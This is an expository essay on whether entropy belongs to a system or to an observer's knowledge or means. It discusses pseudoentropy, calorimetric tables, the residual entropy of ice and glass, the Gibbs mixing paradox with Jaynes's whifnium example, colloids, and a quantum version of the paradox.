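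The encrypted file is awkward for the view that entropy is what an observer doesn't know. The rules of probability assign certainty to everything that follows from the evidence, including consequences that nobody could work out. Jaynes's reading of probability as a state of knowledge therefore describes an ideal reasoner with unlimited time, rather than a real codebreaker, who can have evidence that determines the key and still not know it.

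### Entropy for limited computing power

Cryptographers needed a definition of randomness that accounted for a codebreaker's limited computing power. In the early 1980s Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali studied generators whose next bit no efficient program can predict noticeably better than chance. Predicting the next bit is a version of Shannon's guessing game in which the guesser has a limited number of computing steps. Andrew Yao proved that the output of such a generator also passes every other efficient test of randomness. Such output is called pseudorandom. Yao also proposed measuring a source's entropy by how far efficient programs can compress its output.

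Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby later developed a related definition, now called pseudoentropy. A source has at least k bits of pseudoentropy if no efficient test can tell its output from that of some source with k bits of Shannon entropy. The keystream made from the short key has at most 128 bits of Shannon entropy but, if the method is secure, about 8 million bits of pseudoentropy.

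Håstad and colleagues proved that pseudorandom generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, so cryptographers assume they exist. The evidence for a particular cipher's security is that many people have tried and failed to break it. A claim that a file has 8 million bits of pseudoentropy could therefore turn out to be false if someone breaks the cipher, although the file's Shannon entropy given the message would not change.

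In 2026 Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed a version for machine learning that separates patterns from noise. They consider only programs that run within a set time, and choose the one that minimizes the combined length of the program and the data compressed with it. They call the program's length epiplexity, and it measures how much structure an observer with that much time can learn. The length of the compressed data is the time-bounded entropy. A large collection of English has a lot of both. The encrypted file has almost no learnable structure, and nearly all of its 8 million bits count as time-bounded entropy.

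Entropy of this kind is relative to the operations someone can perform, here steps of computation. It isn't subjective, because a codebreaker who wrongly believes the cipher is easy to break will still fail. But it can change without new evidence. For someone who has the message and enough computing power to try every key, the entropy of the keystream falls from 8 million bits to 128 or less, even before they see the file.

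## A crystal in the laboratory

A chemist can look up the entropy of table salt as easily as its density. At 298 kelvin it is 72.1 joules per kelvin (J/K) for each mole. This figure comes from measurements of heat and involves no code, bet or guess about the next letter. If entropy is ever simply a property of a substance, it should be one for table salt.

### From heat capacities to a table

A calorimeter measures how much heat a sample takes up as it warms. The heat capacity C is the heat needed per degree, so Clausius's rule becomes dS = (C/T) dT. A mole of ice at 100 K needs about 16 joules to warm by one degree, which adds about 0.16 J/K to its entropy. Chemists add up these contributions from the lowest temperature they can reach. Whenever the sample melts or boils, they also add the latent heat divided by the temperature.

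William Giauque and J. W. Stout, chemists at Berkeley, published such a sum for water in 1936. In modern units, it runs as follows:

| Step | Entropy gained (J/K per mole) |
|---|---|
| Ice from 0 to 10 K (extrapolated) | 0.1 |
| Ice from 10 to 273 K | 38.0 |
| Melting at 273 K | 22.0 |
| Liquid from 273 to 298 K | 6.6 |
| Evaporation at 298 K | 147.4 |
| Compressing the vapour to 1 atmosphere | −28.8 |
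| Total | 185.3 |

The extrapolated step is tiny because heat capacity falls towards zero along with the temperature.

The total is only the difference between the entropy of the vapour and that of ice at absolute zero. To get an entropy for the vapour alone, chemists use the third law of thermodynamics, which in its usual form gives every perfect crystal zero entropy at absolute zero. Starikov (2010) remarks in *Many Faces of Entropy or Bayesian Statistical Mechanics* that this can hardly be confirmed by experiment, because nobody can reach that temperature. But the choice of zero has practical consequences. Shirai (2026) points out in *Information, order, complexity, and entropy in materials including biological systems* that the entropies of the ingredients and products help determine how far a chemical reaction goes. Chemists who chose a separate zero for each substance would predict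 the wrong amounts of product.

### Two entropy functions for one crystal

Jaynes's 1965 paper uses a crystal of Rochelle salt, which becomes electrically polarized when someone squeezes or twists it. One experimenter works with temperature, pressure and volume, and finds the entropy as a function of temperature and pressure. Another works on the same crystal with temperature, strain and electric polarization, and finds the entropy as a function of those three. Jaynes concludes that it is meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy until someone has listed the variables. Thermodynamics, he writes, "knows of no such notion as the 'entropy of a physical system'". A thermodynamic system is a body together with a chosen set of variables, so a single crystal corresponds to many thermodynamic systems.

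This example proves less than it seems to, because two functions of different variables can still agree wherever both apply. Suppose the crystal lies at 30 °C with no electric field and nothing twisting it. If both experimenters use the same zero, they will get the same entropy. Now someone turns on an electric field while keeping the temperature and pressure constant. The polarization changes and the crystal exchanges heat with its surroundings, so its entropy changes although neither of the first experimenter's variables has. The first function is incomplete, but it doesn't give the crystal a second, conflicting entropy. (Between about −18 and 24 °C, Jaynes has a stronger case. Rochelle salt then keeps a polarization even without a field, in either of two directions, so temperature and pressure don't fully specify its state even when it is left alone.)

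Carcassi, Aidala and Barbour (2019), in *Variability as a better characterization of Shannon entropy*, quote the Rochelle salt passage and accept that the crystal alone doesn't determine an entropy. They hold that the system and the process together determine it, "regardless of whether an agent knows what process was used". If a colleague turns on the field without telling the first experimenter, the heat still flows. They consider "subjective" an unfortunate word for this dependence on the process.

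### Is there a true entropy?

Jaynes expected the objection that, since each experiment used only some of the crystal's degrees of freedom, there may be a "true" entropy that depends on all of them. On the last page of the paper, in a passage Starikov quotes, Jaynes replies that the search for it does not end until we control the location of each atom independently, at which point "the notion of entropy collapses". Once an experimenter has fixed the position and momentum of every atom, only one microstate is left, so k log W is zero however hot the crystal is.

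Starikov still thinks the search is worthwhile, because nobody will ever have such control in practice. The objector can also restate the claim, suggesting that the true entropy comes from counting every microstate the crystal can reach at its temperature and pressure, whichever variables an experimenter follows. Jaynes's reply doesn't answer this version, since counting all the microstates doesn't require controlling any of them. But someone has to decide which microstates the crystal can reach, and the published tables show how chemists decide.

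### What the tables leave out

About 75.8 per cent of natural chlorine atoms are chlorine-35 and the other 24.2 per cent are chlorine-37. In a grain of salt, the two isotopes are scattered at random over the chlorine sites. By the usual formula for the entropy of mixing, this contributes

−R (0.758 ln 0.758 + 0.242 ln 0.242) = 4.6 J/K

per mole of chlorine atoms. The nucleus of either isotope also has a spin with four possible states, which are almost equally probable at ordinary temperatures and contribute R ln 4, or 11.5 J/K. The sodium nuclei contribute another 11.5. The tabulated 72.1 J/K includes none of this.

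Chemists leave these amounts out because they cancel. Suppose two moles of sodium react with one mole of chlorine gas to make two moles of salt. The gas and the salt each contain two moles of chlorine atoms, with the same proportions of isotopes. Including the isotopes would add 9.2 J/K to the entropy of the gas and 9.2 J/K to that of the salt, so the entropy change would stay the same. The spins cancel too, as long as they can point in any direction both before and after the reaction. Chemists therefore have some freedom in choosing the zero of entropy. They can add any constant for each chlorine atom, provided they add it in every substance that contains chlorine.

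Shirai calls a variable "frozen" if a constraint holds it fixed. Including such a variable only adds a constant to the entropy. His example is the height of water in a reservoir, which doesn't affect the water's thermal properties until someone opens the gate and the water flows down to a power station.

Some laboratories and industrial plants do have to account for entropy that the chemists' table omits. A plant that separates chlorine isotopes has to remove the 4.6 J/K of mixing entropy. To reach temperatures below a thousandth of a kelvin, physicists often use the nuclear spins in copper, which also have four states each. They line up the spins with a strong magnetic field, carry away the heat this releases, isolate the copper and then reduce the field. The copper cools because of the entropy of its spins.

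McGlynn (2025), in *Reminder of Jaynes’ views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics*, defends the distinction between physical and thermodynamic systems, and mentions that Jaynes made a similar point about engineers' steam tables, which ignore certain degrees of freedom. McGlynn says that two experimenters are dealing with different thermodynamic systems if only one of them has the "knowledge and/or means and/or desire" to tell two kinds of atom apart. But these are three different things, as chlorine shows. Chemists know that chlorine has two isotopes, and some of them have the equipment to separate them. They leave out the 4.6 J/K because the reactions they study don't sort the isotopes, not because they are unaware of the difference.

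### The entropy missing from ice

Chemists can also calculate the entropy of water vapour without a calorimeter. They work out from the vapour's spectrum how its molecules rotate and vibrate, then use statistical mechanics to find the number of states available to the molecules. For the conditions in the 1936 table, and again without nuclear spins, the result was 188.7 J/K per mole. The calorimeter had given 185.3, which is lower by 3.4 J/K per mole, with an uncertainty of about 0.2.

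The chemist Linus Pauling had already explained the gap in 1935, when only a rougher measurement was available. In ice, each oxygen atom has four oxygen neighbours, with one hydrogen atom on the line to each of them. Each hydrogen sits nearer to one end of its line. Every oxygen has exactly two hydrogens close to it, forming a water molecule, but the crystal structure doesn't determine which two.

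Pauling counted the arrangements this allows. N molecules have 2N lines between them, and each hydrogen has two possible positions, which makes 2²ᴺ, or 4ᴺ, arrangements. The four hydrogens around any one oxygen can be near or far in 16 ways, of which only 6 put exactly two of them near. If we treat the oxygens as independent, a fraction (6/16)ᴺ of the arrangements is allowed, so

W = 4ᴺ × (6/16)ᴺ = (3/2)ᴺ

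The entropy per mole is therefore R ln(3/2), or 3.37 J/K. The oxygens aren't quite independent, because the lines between them form closed rings. John Nagle allowed for this in 1966 and got 3.41 J/K.

The calorimeter misses this entropy because the allowed arrangements have almost the same energy. As ice cools, its hydrogens stop moving before they settle into the most stable arrangement, so they never give off the heat from which the number of arrangements could be calculated. In 1982 Japanese researchers added a trace of potassium hydroxide to ice, which lets the hydrogens rearrange at lower temperatures. At 72 K much of the ice became ordered, and the calorimeter measured about two thirds of the missing entropy.

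This is strong evidence for an objective count. Pauling's number comes from the geometry of the crystal and the make-up of a water molecule, and it matches the gap between the entropy measured from heat and the entropy calculated from spectra. Anyone who ignored it would make a measurable error. If they took the entropy of ice to be zero at absolute zero and combined the calorimeter's value for ice with the spectroscopic value for vapour, they would predict a vapour pressure too high by a factor of 3/2, which is Pauling's number of arrangements per molecule.

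A follower of Jaynes can accept the number too, because R ln(3/2) is also the uncertainty of someone who knows only that the sample is ordinary ice. But if someone had a complete list of the hydrogen positions in one block, their uncertainty would vanish, while the 3.4 J/K gap between the two routes would stay the same. The ice would still absorb the same heat as it warmed and have the same vapour pressure.

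### One piece of glass

In a glass all the atoms are disordered, not just the hydrogens as in ice. Glycerol forms a glass if it cools too fast to crystallize. To find the entropy of this glass, experimenters add up the entropy the crystal gains as it warms and melts, then subtract the entropy the liquid loses as it cools into a glass. About 20 J/K per mole is left at absolute zero, which physicists call the residual entropy of the glass.

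Any one piece of glass has only one arrangement of atoms, so it isn't obvious why the number of other possible arrangements should affect its entropy. Shirai attributes this question to Daniel Kivelson and Howard Reiss, who asked how a single sample could "know" about the arrangements of other samples. Ermon Eastman and R. T. Milner had given one answer for a random alloy, that we don't know which arrangement the sample has. But if that is the reason, the alloy's residual entropy should disappear once someone maps its atoms, and Shirai objects to a thermodynamic quantity that depends on what people already know.

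Shirai argues that an individual piece of glass has zero entropy at absolute zero. The atoms of a solid, unlike those of a liquid, vibrate around fixed average positions, and Shirai counts these positions among the variables that specify the solid's state, however irregular they are. On this view, the residual entropy is carried over from the liquid and describes the whole class of glasses that could have formed, whereas the sample's heat capacity at low temperatures depends only on its actual arrangement of atoms. Shirai says the same about DNA. A single molecule has one sequence that doesn't change, so any entropy calculated from the number of possible sequences belongs to the type of molecule rather than to any one molecule.

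Shirai specifies the average location of every atom, but above absolute zero the solid still has entropy because the atoms vibrate. Most of the 72.1 J/K in the table for salt comes from such vibrations. Jaynes remarked that entropy collapses once we control the location of each atom, but for it to vanish at room temperature, someone would also have to specify the atoms' motions.

There is a serious objection to giving the individual glass zero entropy. If the entropy drops by 20 J/K when the arrangement freezes, and no corresponding heat flows out, the total entropy of the glass and its surroundings falls, which the second law forbids. Shirai replies that two entropies can be compared only if they are calculated with the same number of state variables, and the liquid has far fewer than the glass. This avoids the contradiction, but it also means the zero value can't be used to predict when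 the glass will melt or how much of it will dissolve, because those calculations compare the glass with a liquid and need the 20 J/K. For an experiment that stays at a few kelvin, either value works, because they differ by a constant.

Eastman and Milner's own experiment is awkward for Shirai too. They used an electrochemical cell on a single sample of alloy, far below its melting point, and found the entropy of the mixed arrangements. Shirai admits that no explanation is generally accepted and conjectures that the cell detected this entropy because electrons in a solid behave like a liquid.

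### When two models are both adequate

The mathematician Arnold Neumaier, in the online essay *Entropy and knowledge*, rejects the idea that entropy depends on knowledge. Engineers calculate the entropy of a single glass of water from a few measured quantities, regardless of what anyone knows about it. In an online discussion, Neumaier adds that entropy can be obtained objectively by measuring how a fluid's free energy changes with temperature. If two people get different entropies for the same thing, he thinks at least one of them has used an inadequate model. Someone who ignores friction will calculate the wrong energy for a swinging pendulum, but we don't conclude that energy depends on the observer.

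Neumaier claims that any two adequate models give the same entropy, and offers water as an example. A more detailed model distinguishes ordinary water molecules from those with one or two atoms of deuterium, the heavy isotope of hydrogen. For normal water, he says, the detailed and simple models give essentially the same results. For water with a lot of added deuterium, the results may differ measurably, which would prove the simple model inadequate.

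However, this example is an easy test because only about one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, so mixing the two isotopes contributes only about 0.025 J/K per mole of water, compared with a tabulated entropy of 70 J/K. Chlorine is a harder test because a model that distinguishes its isotopes gives 4.6 J/K more per mole of atoms than one that doesn't, although both are adequate for making salt. Neumaier's claim is therefore false for the entropies themselves, but it holds for entropy changes in any process that both models describe correctly. The model that ignores isotopes isn't adequate for separating them, so whether a model is adequate depends on what someone is going to do with the chlorine.

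Neumaier's view is closer to Jaynes's than his criticism suggests. He says that a physical system is defined by a choice of observable quantities and equations of motion, and that a coarser description refers to a different system. Jaynes would call these different thermodynamic systems and would also give each its own entropy.

They disagree more about whether there is anything else to find out. Neumaier says that nobody can get information about a system in equilibrium beyond the few numbers that specify its thermodynamic state. That reasonably describes liquid water, whose molecules never stay in one arrangement for long. A solid, though, can keep its arrangement for years. Two pieces of window glass at the same temperature and pressure have different arrangements of atoms, and by Shirai's definition each is in equilibrium as long as its structure stays the same.

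## Two gases that mix

The entropy of mixing chlorine's isotopes cancels out when a chemist makes salt, but not when a plant separates the isotopes. Gibbs met the same difficulty in the 1870s, before anyone knew of isotopes, in a very simple setting. A wall divides a box into equal halves, with half a mole of neon on the left and half a mole of argon on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. When someone slides the wall out, each gas spreads through the whole box, while the temperature, pressure and total energy stay the same.

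At ordinary pressures the two gases hardly affect each other, so each behaves as if it had expanded into an empty half. Doubling the volume of half a mole raises its entropy by ½R ln 2, so the two gases together gain R ln 2, or 5.76 J/K. For n moles in equal parts the gain is nR ln 2. If one gas makes up a fraction f of the molecules and starts with that fraction of the volume, the gain is

ΔS = −nR [f ln f + (1 − f) ln(1 − f)]

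Apart from the factor nR, this is Shannon's formula for a choice with probabilities f and 1 − f. For equal amounts of the two gases, it gives 1 bit per molecule.

The formula gives the same 5.76 J/K for any two different gases, such as hydrogen and carbon dioxide. But with argon on both sides, removing the wall changes nothing that anyone can measure, and chemists put the entropy change at zero. If we could replace the neon with gases more and more like argon, the entropy of mixing would stay at 5.76 J/K until the gases were identical, and then drop to zero. This jump is the best-known form of the Gibbs paradox, although Paillusson (2017), in *Gibbs’ Paradox according to Gibbs and slightly beyond*, asks whether the textbook paradox has much to do with Gibbs's own work.

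### Putting the gases back

Jaynes (1992) argues in *The Gibbs Paradox* that Gibbs had explained the jump by 1874, but in a passage so obscure that readers missed the point for a century. In Jaynes's reconstruction, the explanation depends on what it means to return a system to its original state.

When chemists say that mixing neon with argon raises the entropy, they mean that nobody can undo the mixing without leaving a change somewhere else, such as a lowered weight or some heat moved from a hot body to a cold one. Undoing the mixing means restoring the thermodynamic state, with neon on the left and argon on the right. Each atom has to return to the half it started in, but not to its old position there.

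With argon on both sides, the original state is half a mole of argon in each half. To restore it, someone slides the wall back in. About half the atoms are now on the opposite side from where they started, but the description of the original state doesn't specify which atoms were where. The restoration leaves no change anywhere else, so the entropy hasn't risen. Returning each atom to its own half would be impossible, because nothing marks the atoms and someone would have to have followed the path of every one. In Jaynes's words, the discontinuity is "in what you and I mean" by restoring a state.

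Gibbs also imagined two gases that behave identically in the box but differently in some other environment. When they mix, every atom could follow the same path as in the mixing of a single gas, yet the entropy would rise only for the two different gases. Energy is different, since the same motions of the same masses always have the same energy. Jaynes concludes that entropy can't be a property of the microstate. This conclusion is slightly hasty, because a full description of Gibbs's two gases would include whatever makes them behave differently elsewhere, so their microstates aren't quite the same as those of a single gas. Jaynes's own example avoids this problem by keeping the gas the same and changing only what chemists can do with it.

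### Two kinds of argon

Suppose that argon is really a mixture of two kinds of atom, A1 and A2, which differ only in that A2 dissolves in whifnium, an undiscovered element, and A1 doesn't. Today's chemists can't separate the two kinds or detect the difference. If a box happened to have pure A1 on one side of a wall and pure A2 on the other, they would remove the wall and see nothing happen. They would put the entropy of mixing at zero and correctly predict all their later measurements.

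A century later, whifnium is on sale and chemists can deliberately fill one half with A1 and the other with A2. They assign an entropy of mixing of 5.76 J/K to one mole. If this entropy is physically meaningful, a process that produces the same change reversibly at a constant temperature T should yield TΔS of work, which is 1.73 kilojoules at 300 kelvin.

To obtain part of it, the chemists put a movable whifnium piston next to the wall and then remove the wall. The A2 passes through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides, so it exerts no net force and does no work. The A1 can't get through and pushes the piston to the right. If the piston moves slowly and a heat bath keeps the gas at 300 kelvin, the half mole of A1 does ½RT ln 2, or 0.86 kilojoules, of work as it doubles its volume.

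Extracting the remaining 0.86 kilojoules of work requires a second imaginary element, whafnium, which lets A1 through but not A2. The chemists start with both pistons side by side in the middle. The A1 pushes the whifnium piston to the right and the A2 pushes the whafnium piston to the left, with the mixture growing between them. Together, the gases do 1.73 kilojoules of work. Slowly pushing the pistons back to the middle takes the same amount of work and separates the gases again.

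The work comes from heat that the bath supplies, so the bath loses entropy. Someone who has never heard of A1 and A2 will think that the argon ended up as it began, and will add up the entropy changes differently from someone who has:

| Experiment | Work (kJ) | Change in the bath (J/K) | Total change if argon has two kinds (J/K) | Total change if argon is one gas (J/K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selective piston | 0 | 0 | +5.76 | 0 |
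| Whifnium piston | 0.86 | −2.88 | +2.88 | −2.88 |
| Both pistons | 1.73 | −5.76 | 0 | −5.76 |

To the uninformed onlooker, the last column shows a violation of the second law. He can check with a thermometer and a calorimeter that 1.73 kilojoules of heat left the bath and turned entirely into work, while the argon kept its temperature, pressure and energy. The informed chemists see an ordinary reversible process. But someone who knew that A2 is a mixture of two kinds, and who had a piston made of yet another element, whoofnium, could show them an apparent violation too.

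Jaynes therefore restricts the second law to the claim that nobody can reproducibly make the entropy fall by manipulating only the macrovariables that define the macrostate. The law doesn't imply that a fall in entropy is impossible, or even improbable. Someone who controls another variable could violate any stronger version of the law, so an experimenter who sees an apparent violation should first look for such a variable.

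The law can still be tested after a variable is added to the list, because the experimenter has to find the variable and not merely suppose that it exists. Once the variable is on the list, the law makes a new prediction, in this case that no arrangement of the two pistons will yield more than 1.73 kilojoules.

### Was the uninformed chemist wrong?

Many readers will think the two argons differed all along. The box could have delivered 1.73 kilojoules before anyone discovered whifnium, just as a seam of coal could have heated a house before anyone dug it up. On this view, the entropy of mixing was always 5.76 J/K, and the chemist who wrote down zero made an excusable mistake. Neumaier, who blames such disagreements on inadequate models, would presumably agree.

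The objection is right about the second law in its unrestricted form. The uninformed chemist would be wrong to claim that nobody could ever get work out of this box, since the two pistons do. But the value of zero led to no false predictions about experiments with ordinary pistons. Chemists who know about whifnium can keep using zero and be right about every experiment that doesn't involve it. Both values are correct, zero for ordinary pistons and 5.76 J/K for selective ones.

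One could still hold that the true entropy counts every difference between the particles. Jaynes thought there would always be another difference to discover, but this seems doubtful for atoms. Frenkel (2013) points out in *Why Colloidal Systems can be described by Statistical Mechanics* that nobody will ever be able to distinguish particles that are identical in the quantum sense, whatever they know or want to know. If atoms differ in only a finite number of ways, there is a largest possible entropy of mixing. It would be relative to all the operations that the laws of physics allow, and no discovery could change it. This definition is reasonable for argon, but it works badly for larger particles, which differ in far too many ways.

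Jaynes's account has a weakness too. He says that the entropy of mixing represents "human information" and compares extracting work to fishing, where the number of fish you catch is an objective fact but depends on what you know about how fish behave. However, a net left in the right place by luck catches just as many. If the uninformed chemist bought a whifnium piston believing it was steel, it would still move and lift a weight. A chemist who had read everything about whifnium but didn't own any would get no work. In Jaynes's story the new knowledge and the new pistons arrive together, so we can't tell from it which makes the difference. These variations suggest that the pistons do, which fits the means-relative view that Myrvold (2020) defends in *The Science of ΘΔcs*.

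### Counting with and without labels

The puzzle comes back when we calculate the entropy by counting microstates. If each of N molecules has its own label and can be anywhere in a volume V, the number of microstates is proportional to Vᴺ, and the entropy is Nk ln V plus a part that depends on the temperature. Suppose each half of the box has volume V and contains N molecules of the same gas. Removing the wall then changes the volume term from 2Nk ln V to 2Nk ln 2V, so the calculated entropy rises by 2Nk ln 2, although nothing measurable has happened.

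Textbooks fix this by dividing the number of microstates by N!, the number of ways to permute N labels. Since ln N! is about N ln N − N, the entropy becomes Nk ln(V/N) + Nk, so twice as much gas in twice the volume has twice the entropy. Physicists call such a quantity extensive. The usual justification is that exchanging two identical atoms doesn't produce a new quantum state, and Frenkel quotes Kerson Huang, who wrote in a well-known textbook that the division can't be understood classically.

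Clausius's rule doesn't determine whether entropy is extensive. As Jaynes explains, Clausius added up heat along paths on which no matter enters or leaves the body, so we can add any function of the number of molecules, N, to the entropy without affecting the result. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli saw that extensivity is a separate condition. If we impose it, the added function must be −kN ln N plus a constant times N, which is the N! in another form.

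According to Tseng and Caticha's *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox* (2001), Harold Grad and Nico van Kampen reached much the same conclusions as Jaynes, though they used conventional statistical mechanics rather than his theory of inference. All three held that experiments usually do not show whether entropy is extensive, that a system has many entropies, and that the resolution of the experiment determines whether to treat the particles as distinguishable. Van Kampen wrote that what matters is not whether the particles are identical in the eyes of God but "merely in the eyes of the beholder".

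Tseng and Caticha connect these many entropies by Shannon's grouping rule. They put all N! microstates that differ only by a permutation of the particles into one group. The rule then gives

entropy of the microstates = entropy of the groups + ln N!

in units of k. Neither entropy corrects the other. One is the information needed to specify which particle is where, and the other is the information needed to specify only where there are particles. While N stays fixed they differ by a constant, so either will predict the right heat and work. If a new experiment reveals two kinds of particle, the groups become smaller, because they now include only permutations within each kind. The smaller groups don't turn into the larger ones as the two kinds become more alike, so there is no reason to expect the entropy of mixing to shrink gradually. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*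 (2008) reaches the same conclusion and credits Gibbs with seeing that quantum theory has no bearing on it.

Tseng and Caticha describe entropy as a property of our description of a system, but their analysis limits which descriptions we can use. Once particles can move between two vessels, a chemist needs the chemical potential, a quantity that is equal in both vessels when the net flow stops. Only the entropy of the groups gives a chemical potential that doesn't depend on the size of the vessel. A chemist who used the labelled entropy of each vessel would wrongly predict a flow between two connected vessels of different sizes that hold the same gas at the same pressure.

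Zhang (2026), in *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle*, treats the molecules as labelled and does not divide by N!. If both halves contain the same gas, nobody knows which N of the 2N molecules are on the left. There are (2N)!/(N!)² possibilities, and giving them equal probability adds about 2Nk ln 2 to the entropy before the wall is removed. Removing the wall eliminates this term, but each molecule can now be in either half, which adds the same amount, so the total stays the same. With neon on one side and argon on the other, we know which molecules are on each side, so the extra term is absent at the start and the entropy rises when the wall is removed.

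For 100 molecules of one gas, 50 on each side, the two amounts don't quite cancel. The entropy rises by 2.5 nats, compared with 69.3 for two different gases, because the wall no longer keeps exactly 50 molecules on each side. For a mole, the rise is only about 28 nats, compared with 4 × 10²³ for two different gases.

Under Zhang's method, entropy is no longer additive. Two flasks of argon on a shelf have more entropy together than the sum of their separate entropies, because we don't know which atoms are in which flask. This doesn't make any prediction wrong, but it would be inconvenient in a table of entropies per mole. *The Gibbs Paradox and the Distinguishability of Identical Particles* (2010) likewise accepts that entropy has to be extensive in thermodynamics but not necessarily in statistical mechanics.

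Zhang replies to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that information has objective consequences, since it determines how much work someone can extract. Even with one gas, someone who knew which side each molecule started on could in principle build a membrane that let through only the molecules from one side. But here too, the membrane would work whether or not its owner knew why.

### Particles that are all different

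If N! comes from the quantum identity of atoms, it shouldn't apply to particles that differ from one another. Physicists can test this with colloids, liquids such as milk and paint that have small particles suspended in them. *Testing the Foundations of Classical Entropy* (Cates and Manoharan, 2015) describes a typical sample as a trillion spheres about a thousandth of a millimetre across, each containing about a trillion atoms. No two spheres are exactly alike, yet these suspensions form the phases that physicists calculate by treating the spheres as indistinguishable. Cates and Manoharan borrow the word "undistinguished" for particles that someone could tell apart but doesn't.

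Frenkel shows where the N! comes from in this case. Two vessels, with volumes V₁ and V₂, are connected by a small hole. If we decide which N₁ particles are in the first vessel and which N₂ are in the second, the labelled count is V₁ to the power N₁ times V₂ to the power N₂. If that were the whole count and the first vessel were larger, the maximum would occur with every particle in the first vessel. Real particles spread out evenly instead. The count is missing the number of ways to choose which particles go where, N!/(N₁!N₂!). There are six ways to divide four particles into two and two, but only one way to put all four on the left. With this factor, the maximum falls at equal densities, and the factorials of N₁ and N₂ are the ones textbooks attribute to quantum mechanics.

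So indistinguishability isn't needed for an extensive entropy. Colloids also show the problem with counting every difference between particles. Two glasses of milk from the same bottle have no droplet in common, so if every difference counts, pouring them together raises the entropy by 1 bit per droplet, as with neon and argon. For a trillion droplets at 300 kelvin, this would correspond to three billionths of a joule of work, and extracting it would require a membrane that recognised each droplet. Frenkel imagines giving every particle a name. If we count a new state whenever the particle called Julius Caesar crosses from one vessel to the other, the suspension never reaches equilibrium, because its state keeps changing.

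The physicist Shang-Keng Ma wanted entropy to belong to the system alone. He defined W as the phase volume that the system can explore during the experiment, regardless of what anyone chooses to distinguish. Cates and Manoharan test this definition on a suspension of hard spheres that fill 56 per cent of its volume. The suspension starts as a fluid, in which the spheres trade places, and soon becomes a crystal, in which they practically never do. By Ma's definition, freezing therefore lowers the entropy by k ln N!, or about 27k per sphere for a trillion spheres. Freezing also raises the entropy, because each sphere has more room to move around its own site. This gain per sphere is the same in any large sample, but the loss per sphere grows with the size of the sample. In a large enough sample the loss exceeds the gain, so colloidal crystals shouldn't exist, yet people routinely make them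 in laboratories.

Ma's definition fails because it counts only one crystal. The fluid could turn into any of N! crystals, each with the spheres arranged differently among the sites. Ma's followers can add an entropy for the other crystals, but that means counting states the system can't reach, which the definition was meant to avoid. Shirai's zero entropy for a single piece of glass had the same drawback, since it couldn't be compared with the entropy of the liquid.

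Cates and Manoharan conclude that entropy is "informatic", meaning that it depends on which microstates observers choose to treat as equivalent. The experiment does rule out Ma's definition, but the observer's choice matters less than their conclusion suggests. A microscopist who tracks every sphere will see the suspension freeze at the same density as everyone else. For her, any particular arrangement of labelled spheres has almost no chance of forming, but the probabilities of all N! arrangements still add up to nearly 1.

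Labelling particles can help explain how often different arrangements occur. Six spheres that attract each other at very short range can form an octahedron or a lopsided cluster of three tetrahedra. Both shapes have 12 contacts and so practically the same energy, and the clusters can change from one into the other, but experimenters find the lopsided shape 96 per cent of the time, 24 times as often as the octahedron. Six labelled spheres can fill the six positions in 720 ways. An octahedron looks the same in 24 orientations, so only 720/24 = 30 of these ways are distinct. The lopsided cluster looks the same in only two, which leaves 360. This makes it 12 times as common, and its looser vibrations account for most of the remaining factor of 2. The ratio depends on choosing to sort clusters by shape, but anyone who sorts them that way can check it by experiment.

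Real colloids also vary in size, and people can sort them into fractions. Frenkel finds that the entropy of mixing then depends on how finely they can sort. Eight equally full size classes contribute 2.08k per particle, and each time every class is split in half, the total rises by 0.69k, without limit, just as finer marks did for the speck on the ruler. But the part that grows without limit is the same for every phase of the suspension, so it cancels when we calculate which phases can coexist.

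### A hidden label that affects the positions

In all these cases, an experimenter whose equipment doesn't respond to the difference between two gases can extract no work from mixing them. In *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox*, Yadin, Morris and Adesso (2020) found that this rule fails in quantum mechanics.

The model is a box with d cells, all with the same energy, and n particles on each side. The particles on the left have spin up (↑) and those on the right have spin down (↓). The spin is only a label and doesn't affect the energy. An informed observer can read the spins but can't flip them. An ignorant observer has no access to spin and can act only on the positions. In classical physics, the ignorant observer would find practically no entropy of mixing, as Jaynes held.

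Quantum particles of the same type must obey a rule about exchange. For the particles called bosons, the state of the whole system has to stay the same when two of them trade places, and trading places includes both position and spin. Take one particle with spin up in cell i on the left and one with spin down in cell j on the right. Write ij when particle 1 is in cell i and particle 2 in cell j, and ↑↓ when particle 1 has spin up and particle 2 has spin down. Leaving out an overall factor, the state is

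(ij)(↑↓) + (ji)(↓↑) = ½ (ij + ji)(↑↓ + ↓↑) + ½ (ij − ji)(↑↓ − ↓↑)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the left. The spin state ↑↓ + ↓↑ is symmetric, meaning that exchange leaves it unchanged, and is one of three such states, called the triplet. The state ↑↓ − ↓↑, called the singlet, is antisymmetric, meaning that exchange reverses its sign. The whole state must not change sign, so the singlet can occur only with antisymmetric positions. The two terms have equal weight, so the positions of our two particles are symmetric half the time and antisymmetric half the time. If both particles had spin up, the state would be (ij + ji)(↑↑), and their positions would always be symmetric.

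The hidden difference in spin therefore affects the positions, and a device that does not respond to spin can detect it. Yadin and colleagues describe sending the two particles through a beam splitter, which mixes cells i and j equally. Both particles come out in the same cell if the positions are symmetric, and one comes out in each if they are antisymmetric. Finding one particle in each cell shows that the spins were different, though not which particle had which. Experimenters know this effect well from pairs of photons.

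With a single pair the ignorant observer gains nothing from it, but with many particles the result changes completely. These are the entropy increases, in nats, for a gas so thin that two particles hardly ever share a cell:

| Particles on each side | Different spins, informed observer | Different spins, ignorant observer | Same spin throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 138.6 | 135.7 | 2.9 |
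| 3 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²³ | about 28 less | about 28 |

Since the energy doesn't change, each observer can extract at most kT times the figure in the table as work. The last row is for one mole of gas in total. At 300 kelvin, the informed observer could extract 1.73 kilojoules, and the ignorant observer could extract about 10⁻¹⁹ joules less.

This follows from the number of states each observer can distinguish. If particles occupy N particular cells and n of them have spin up, there are N!/(n!(N − n)!) ways to distribute the spins over the cells. A classical observer who can't see spin can't distinguish any of these distributions. A quantum observer who also can't see spin can distinguish exactly that many states, but each is a combination of several distributions, like the sum and the difference for a single pair. The small shortfall arises because this observer can't control which type of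 symmetry will occur.

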